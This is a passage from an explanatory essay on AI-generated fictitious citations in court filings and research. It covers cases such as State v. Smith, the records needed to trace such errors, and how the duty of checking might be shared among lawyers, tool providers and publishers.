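Almost all of these cases come from finished documents, without the conversations that produced them. Even AI's involvement can be uncertain. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. A tracker of AI incidents still listed the case.

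When AI was responsible for an error, the conversation may have been short. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a British prosecutor who cited an invented case, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. Linardon and colleagues started a new session for every review, so the invented references in their study did not result from long conversations.

The Delaware brief is closer to grounding drift because the lawyer used AI to revise an existing text. But without the earlier draft and the transcript, nobody can tell whether the AI introduced the errors in the quotations or they were already in the lawyer's draft.

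To trace an error like that, an investigator would need:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Full transcript with numbered turns | When the claim first appeared and when it changed |
| The turn at which each source entered, with its text | Whether the model had the source and what it said |
| Any compaction summaries | Whether the figure or citation disappeared there |
| Model name, version and date | Whether the model changed during the work |
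| Drafts from before and after each AI edit | Whether the AI or a person introduced the error |

Linardon and colleagues published their prompts and GPT-4o's replies, so other researchers can at least examine how each error appeared. Few firms or lawyers publish their conversations, which may contain confidential material.

One transcript could show that a citation changed at turn 30, but not that the length of the conversation caused the change. To test that, researchers would need to ask the same question in a new conversation with the same source. They would also need transcripts for sound reports as well as faulty ones. If 70% of faulty reports came from conversations of more than 20 turns, and 70% of sound reports did too, those figures would not be evidence that length causes errors.

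### Who should do the checking

Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for checking its citations. In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska court repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule requiring filings to include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The legal writer Bryan Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, argues that relying uncritically on invented authorities is worse than carelessness because it suggests the lawyer has given up independent judgment.

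The Delaware court applied this strictly, ordering the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally, according to Brinsa. It didn't penalise the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The ruling keeps responsibility clear, but the case also shows that policies and training don't guarantee that lawyers will check their work.

The argument for having providers do more of the work is that they sell the tools and can fix a fault for all their users at once. NexLaw (2026), a legal software company, relays a report that some lawyers now blame their research tools and imply they didn't know the tools could make mistakes. That excuse is weak after years of publicity about false citations, but UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave false information 17–33% of the time, even though they looked up documents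 before answering.

Providers' choices seem to matter. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that improvement over time depended on the provider. Charlotin, too, considers false citations "mostly a technical issue".

Others want publishers and conferences to share the work of checking references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* calls for conferences to require checks that each reference exists and that its details and identifiers match. Linardon and colleagues suggest that journals use plagiarism software, since a reference that matches published text is probably real. But this method would also accept invented references that other papers have already copied.

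The two sides disagree less if the work is divided by type of check. Providers are better placed to check whether a source exists, because software can do this before the user sees the answer. Whether the source supports the claim depends partly on what the user wants to argue, so the person who signs the document should judge that. Providers could help by showing the relevant passage beside each claim and letting users save a transcript that records when each source entered the conversation. The main risk is that users will take a provider's "source found" label as confirmation that the claim is true.
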